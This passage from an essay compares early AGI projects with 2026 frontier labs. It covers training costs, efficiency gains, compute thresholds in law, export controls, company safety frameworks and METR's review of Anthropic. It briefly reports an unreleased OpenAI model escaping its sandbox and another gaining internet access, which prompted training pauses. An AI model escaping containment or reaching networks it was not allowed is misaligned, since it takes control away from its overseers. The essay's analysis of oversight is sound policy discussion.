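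The DeepSeek team wrote that the sum covered only the final run. It excluded earlier research, the trial runs used to choose the design, and salaries. Because it was based on a rental price, it also didn't reflect the cost of owning the chips, which outside analysts put at more than $1 billion for all of DeepSeek's servers. The trial runs probably cost more than the final one. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, and found that final runs used less than half of research compute at all three.

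The figure is still useful, because it gives a price for training. V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion pieces. The rule of 6 × N × D then gives the compute:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing $5.6 million by this gives about $1.70 for every 10¹⁸ operations, or $170 million for 10²⁶. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. Its largest models may have used more. At DeepSeek's price, the final run for most of these models would therefore cost at most $170 million. That is less than 2% of the almost $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending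 is increasing by 4x per year*).

The cost of final training runs has been rising, but more slowly than other spending on compute. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the cost of the chips and energy for frontier runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's later data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. The cost therefore about doubled each year. By contrast, Anthropic's total compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. Much of the difference goes on experiments and on answering customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

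A newcomer with $170 million could rent enough chips for one run of that size, but would first need to know what to train. The larger laboratories learn this from thousands of smaller runs.

### Ten people and $1 billion

Some new laboratories have tried to do that research with very few people. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion when it had about ten employees and roughly $2 billion more the next year. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in July 2025, before releasing a product. Both groups were smaller than Webmind at its peak, but their first investors gave them many times what Cyc spent in four decades.

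Sutskever had by then changed his mind a second time. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years of simply making models larger were ending, and that AI was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He pointed out that AlexNet used two graphics cards and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. He also argued that because large rivals spend much of their money on serving customers, the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in fundraising.

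Sutskever is right that serving customers takes a large share of compute. But OpenAI's compute budget for 2025 was around $17 billion, judging by Epoch AI's statement that the $50 billion planned for 2026 was roughly triple the year before. If half of that went to serving customers, more than $8 billion was left for research and training. The $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by then would have covered about four months of that spending. A small group may not need to match it if its ideas are better, though Sutskever made a similar bet in 2016 and gave it up within 16 months.

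### Catching up with less

Progress in methods helps groups with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, puts models that took different tests on one scale. Each model has a capability C, each test has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a test when its capability (C) equals the test's difficulty (D), and 88% when α(C − D) is 2, where α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. This lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. Ho's group estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

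At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about 15 months, or 1.28 years, because 6^1.28 is about 10. With a hundredth, it would take about 31 months. This assumes that the developer learns the new methods, which is less certain now that the leading laboratories publish fewer of them.

Some companies have done better than this. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for six models. Those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

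| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute, in operations | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

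Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a reduction that large would take 16 months. One possible reason it happened faster is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, which gives the follower some of the benefit of the leader's experiments without having to run them. Kimi K2.5 looks even more efficient next to Grok 4, which used almost 90 times as much compute and scored no higher, but many researchers think xAI was using more chips to make up for less efficient methods.

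DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of these models, and anyone with powerful enough computers can download and run them. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap is wider in some areas. By October, the leading open model in Epoch AI's tests of hacking skills was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which performed as well as the best closed models had six or seven months before. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar result from the British government's AI institute, a lag of four to seven months. GLM-5.3 is still capable enough that Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

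The companies behind these models are not really small. Alibaba is one of the largest firms in China, and the country's six leading AI companies together earn billions of dollars a year from AI, about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their results show that a developer can stay within a few months of the leaders using perhaps a tenth of the compute for the final training run, but nobody has shown that it can be done with a thousandth.

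### Programmers who rent by the hour

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do much of the work that once required a large staff. In 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. Webmind's last system had about 750,000 lines of Java, and the company's office in Brazil had needed several months to rewrite an earlier version of its core.

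Unlike Goertzel, Sumner started from a working program. The agents could compare their version of Bun with the original and correct whatever differed, which agents can't do for a new theory of the mind. They would have helped greatly with Webmind's supporting code and could have tried its hundreds of settings, but someone would still have had to provide a score showing whether the system was getting closer to general intelligence.

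Training a language model does come with such a score, and agents are already speeding up that work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes to them most of a rough doubling in the pace of improvement at Anthropic. They also use a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month. A laboratory with ten people can run thousands of agents, but one with 4,000 people and a million chips can afford to run more. Agents have greatly reduced the disadvantage of having a small staff, but they have increased the disadvantage of having a small budget.

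### What Goertzel's $25 million would buy

In 2010, Goertzel planned to build an AGI toddler with 33 people over five years for $25 million. At the price of DeepSeek's final run, and without allowing for inflation, that money would now buy about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about 50 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 and 70% of what it used for GPT-4. Nothing would be left for salaries or trial runs. If Goertzel spent half of the money on people and half of the rest on experiments, he could afford one final run about the size of DeepSeek's. With good published methods, he might produce a respectable model a year or two behind the leaders.

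He would get further by starting from an existing model than by training one. He could download any of the open-weight models above for free, and his 33 people could spend their five years adapting it, connecting it to a robot or building the Atomspace around it. The price of using AI is falling even faster than the price of training it. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games had dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, tasks that cost $25 million to do with the models of 2023 would cost about $11,000 three years later.

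The money would not buy a place among the nine. At the rate Anthropic was spending on compute in the autumn of 2026, $25 million would last less than six hours.

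## What oversight could reach then, and what it can reach now

A government inspector sent in 2005 to find every group trying to build general AI would have found Cycorp, Numenta, Adaptive AI, Novamente and the Singularity Institute by reading the right mailing lists. Each had at most a few dozen programmers working on ordinary office computers. Their code was private, and nobody needed permission to write it.

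The inspector could have learned very little from the machines. A hundred good PCs of that year, each doing about 10¹⁰ operations a second, would have done about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations in a year. European law now presumes that a model carries special risks at about 300,000 times that amount. IBM's BlueGene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would have needed about 1,100 years to reach that threshold.

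Reading the code would not have helped overseers much, since even the builders could not judge their own progress. Goertzel's estimate of how much he had finished, for example, fell over the years. Funding was the one practical means of oversight. American military agencies paid for much of Soar and part of Cyc and could have attached safety conditions, but they had no reason to with either program.

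### Trusting the builder

The safety proposals of the time therefore addressed the builders. Yudkowsky first wanted to leave decisions to whoever understood the AI best, and then to give the program lasting goals, which nobody outside the project could have checked. Goertzel preferred to learn from experiments, but that left the experimenter to decide when to stop.

This made sense given what these people believed. If building a mind took only a good design and a cluster of PCs, outsiders had nothing they could count to monitor the work.

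DeepMind's founders did a little better in 2014, when they sold the company to Google and got it to promise an ethics board and a ban on military uses. But the public could not enforce this private agreement. In February 2025 Google dropped its own published pledge not to build AI for weapons.

### What scale made visible

A frontier training run leaves traces that Novamente's work did not. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about two months to do 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 62,000 chips for two months. Those chips would draw roughly 70 megawatts, as much as 55,000 American homes. Somebody has to approve a building and a power connection of that size.

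The chips come from a handful of companies and cross borders in bulk. The staff number thousands, and some of them talk to outsiders. Companies that raise money from the public must publish accounts, which is how outsiders know what Anthropic has promised its suppliers.

These traces have limits. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at about 20 million H100 equivalents, so the 62,000 chips are 0.3% of it. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers. Governments therefore require developers to report.

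### How the laws count

The main legal tool is the compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer. Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

| Law | Threshold | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | All compute used to improve the model before release, including pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning |
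| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Essentially the same as California, after amendments |

The difference over synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, can decide whether a law applies. Take a model that uses 100 billion weights for each piece of text and trains on 10 trillion pieces. By the rule of 6 × N × D, training takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. Now suppose that a model ten times as large wrote half of that text. Writing a piece takes about two operations per weight, so this adds

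2 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹²) = 10²⁵ operations

and the total under the European count is 1.6 × 10²⁵. The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. In California the same model is still far below the threshold, since SB 53 does not mention synthetic data.

A company whose model exceeds the European threshold must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a smaller model, for example because it has very many users. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

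SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A developer with a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that Anthropic was the first major company to publish its plan, days before the law took effect in January 2026. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic was spending on compute about every 13 minutes that autumn.

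Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, SB 315 also requires outside auditors to check that companies follow their own safety policies.

### Strong models below the threshold

Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train poses a problem for California and New York. A clarification passed on in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) indicates that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it close to how California counts. Some of these models advanced the frontier when they were released, yet SB 53 does not require a report on any of them.

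Anthropic as a company is probably still covered. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold. One such model makes the company a frontier developer, which must publish a framework, but release reports are required only for models above the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, drew the same lesson. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that relying only on a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models and had left an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks it trains models more efficiently.

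A lower compute threshold would help for a while. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers can do with 10²⁵ operations what took 10²⁶ about 15 months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates for four models, two of them speculative, show that compute is already only loosely related to ability.

| Model | Training compute, in operations | Capability score | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
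| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

On these figures, the European threshold covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which scores 22 points higher. The Commission can change the threshold by itself. In California a state department will review the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

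Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories measure progress by pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considered this a much better measure than compute, because much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently.

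Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss figures. He objected that a limit on loss would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which loss leaves out, and that loss is easy to game. He thought loss was useful for research but incomplete as the basis for a limit. His charts also included three internal models from August, September and November that Anthropic had not released, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes.

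The laws are also weaker for unreleased models. The AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using frontier models internally, but the public can't read them.

### Chips that cross borders

Export controls apply earlier, to the hardware. In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip's score under the rule is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is therefore about 990 × 16 = 15,840, over three times the limit of 4,800.

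The first version had a second test, the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has slower links. The government closed this loophole a year later, but DeepSeek had already bought H800s, and it trained V3 on them. Its engineers worked hard to get around the slow links. In December 2025 the American government loosened the policy and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers.

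Enforcement is difficult because even a small number of chips can be useful. The 2,048 chips used to train V3 are about one in 10,000 of the world's stock. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China through the company Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he said he had not known about it and that lawmakers were planning more hearings.

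Chip export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, who still lag by some months and are short of chips. They do little for oversight in the ordinary sense, since they mainly restrict who may own a chip, and regulators don't learn from them what the owner trains with it. MIRI's proposed halt would need much stronger measures that continuously track where chips are and how they are used. The less an AI's ability depends on compute, the smaller the clusters that inspectors would have to find.

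### Rules that companies write for themselves

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed "if-then" safety commitments. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping people with only basic training make a biological weapon, and promises not to proceed without adequate safeguards if a model gains that ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the documents that set out these commitments frontier AI safety frameworks. SB 53 made such frameworks a legal requirement for large developers but let them decide the contents.

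OpenAI provided the best test of such a framework in 2026. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI had paused frontier training work and moved resources to safety.

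A month later another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It admitted it could not yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the rules OpenAI had adopted by November. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

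OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in two months, which is evidence that a framework can affect what a company does. But OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether the model was near it, and decided when the pause should end. On those points the public depended on the builders' judgement, much as it would have in 2005.

Frameworks also need tests that work, because a company can't act on a threshold if it can't tell when it has crossed it. Open Philanthropy made this point about if-then commitments in general. In November METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

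### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough outside assessment of a frontier laboratory yet published, and one like it would have been hard to imagine for any of the early projects. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided its models free for the work.

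The access was useful because Anthropic's public statements were less careful than its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

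METR was free to disagree with Anthropic in public, and it did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

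Anthropic then had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rivals move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised it. The benchmark analysis it could publish gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. So from the published analysis alone, an outsider can't tell a slight speed-up from a near tripling, and has to trust METR for the rest. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

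METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. This is a bigger problem for the compute thresholds than Kaplan's figure, because the laws are based on training compute, which does not explain the change regulators most want to know about.

Evaluators depend heavily on the companies they evaluate. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A mandatory audit would partly solve this problem, because a company could no longer turn away an auditor it disliked.

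Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic now also plans to let several outside organisations place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would go well beyond what METR had, if Anthropic follows through and gives up its veto over what the evaluators publish.

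### Three bills in Congress

Congress moved towards binding AI rules during 2026. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate that government, not the companies, should set binding standards, and that audits should be mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026). By early December three serious bills were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

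Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of the research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues call the act the strongest of the three.

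Of the methods in these bills, only testing from the inside directly addresses what METR found, because it doesn't depend on a compute count or a company's consent. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, and at the present pace any threshold it set would be out of date by then. Only one Republican had backed the bill. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

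### Are few builders easier to supervise?

Some people think the concentration of frontier AI in about nine companies is good for safety. A regulator can know every developer by name, send inspectors to each, and ask all of them to stop at once. In 2005 a regulator could never have been sure it had found every small group, and a licensing scheme like Schiff's would be hard to imagine with a thousand applicants.

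Others fear that companies of this size will end up overseeing the regulators meant to oversee them. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law, which Transformer read as a sign that the leading companies did not expect the law to burden them much.

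Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that he wants rules to protect his own company. He told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, exempting firms with low revenue or small training budgets. He agreed that the need for compute tends to concentrate economic power, but thought this was very different from having only one or a few companies.

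The exemptions matter because, without a revenue test, the lower threshold that Anthropic favours would cover quite small groups. At DeepSeek's price, 10²⁵ operations cost about $17 million, less than Goertzel wanted for his AGI toddler.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Concentration makes the builders easier to watch because, unlike the groups of 2005, each has large data centres that an inspector can examine. It doesn't make them easier to overrule, which depends on whether the regulator has its own staff and access, and a budget that the companies don't control. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about companies that agreed to be examined.

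### Goertzel's network without an owner

Goertzel would rather AGI had no central owner. In 2017 he helped found SingularityNET, an online marketplace where anyone can offer an AI program and programs can buy services from one another. It records payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. He argues that an AGI will take on the purposes of whoever builds and pays for it, so a company's AGI will learn to sell and an army's will learn to fight. In his view, if AGI grows out of a network with thousands of contributors, nobody can direct it toward a private goal and no government can seize it.

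A decentralized network is a serious answer to the fear of concentrated power, but it leaves the oversight measures in this section with no one to act on. SB 53 places duties on developers with revenue, and a network has no such developer. Nobody could carry out a halt order at all, let alone in 35 seconds. Goertzel could reply that a bad government couldn't halt the network either, but in 2010 he himself proposed a highly centralized authority, a benevolent "AGI Nanny" that would watch over humanity.

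Training one neural network across many home computers is also difficult, because the chips have to exchange corrections constantly and home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. Goertzel's design, Hyperon, depends less on this kind of training, but nobody has shown that it can compete with models that rely on it.

The decentralisation that has happened came from Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. This spreads power widely, and no one can withdraw a model once its weights are public. When Epoch AI's researchers used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, Z.ai had no way to stop them or anyone else.
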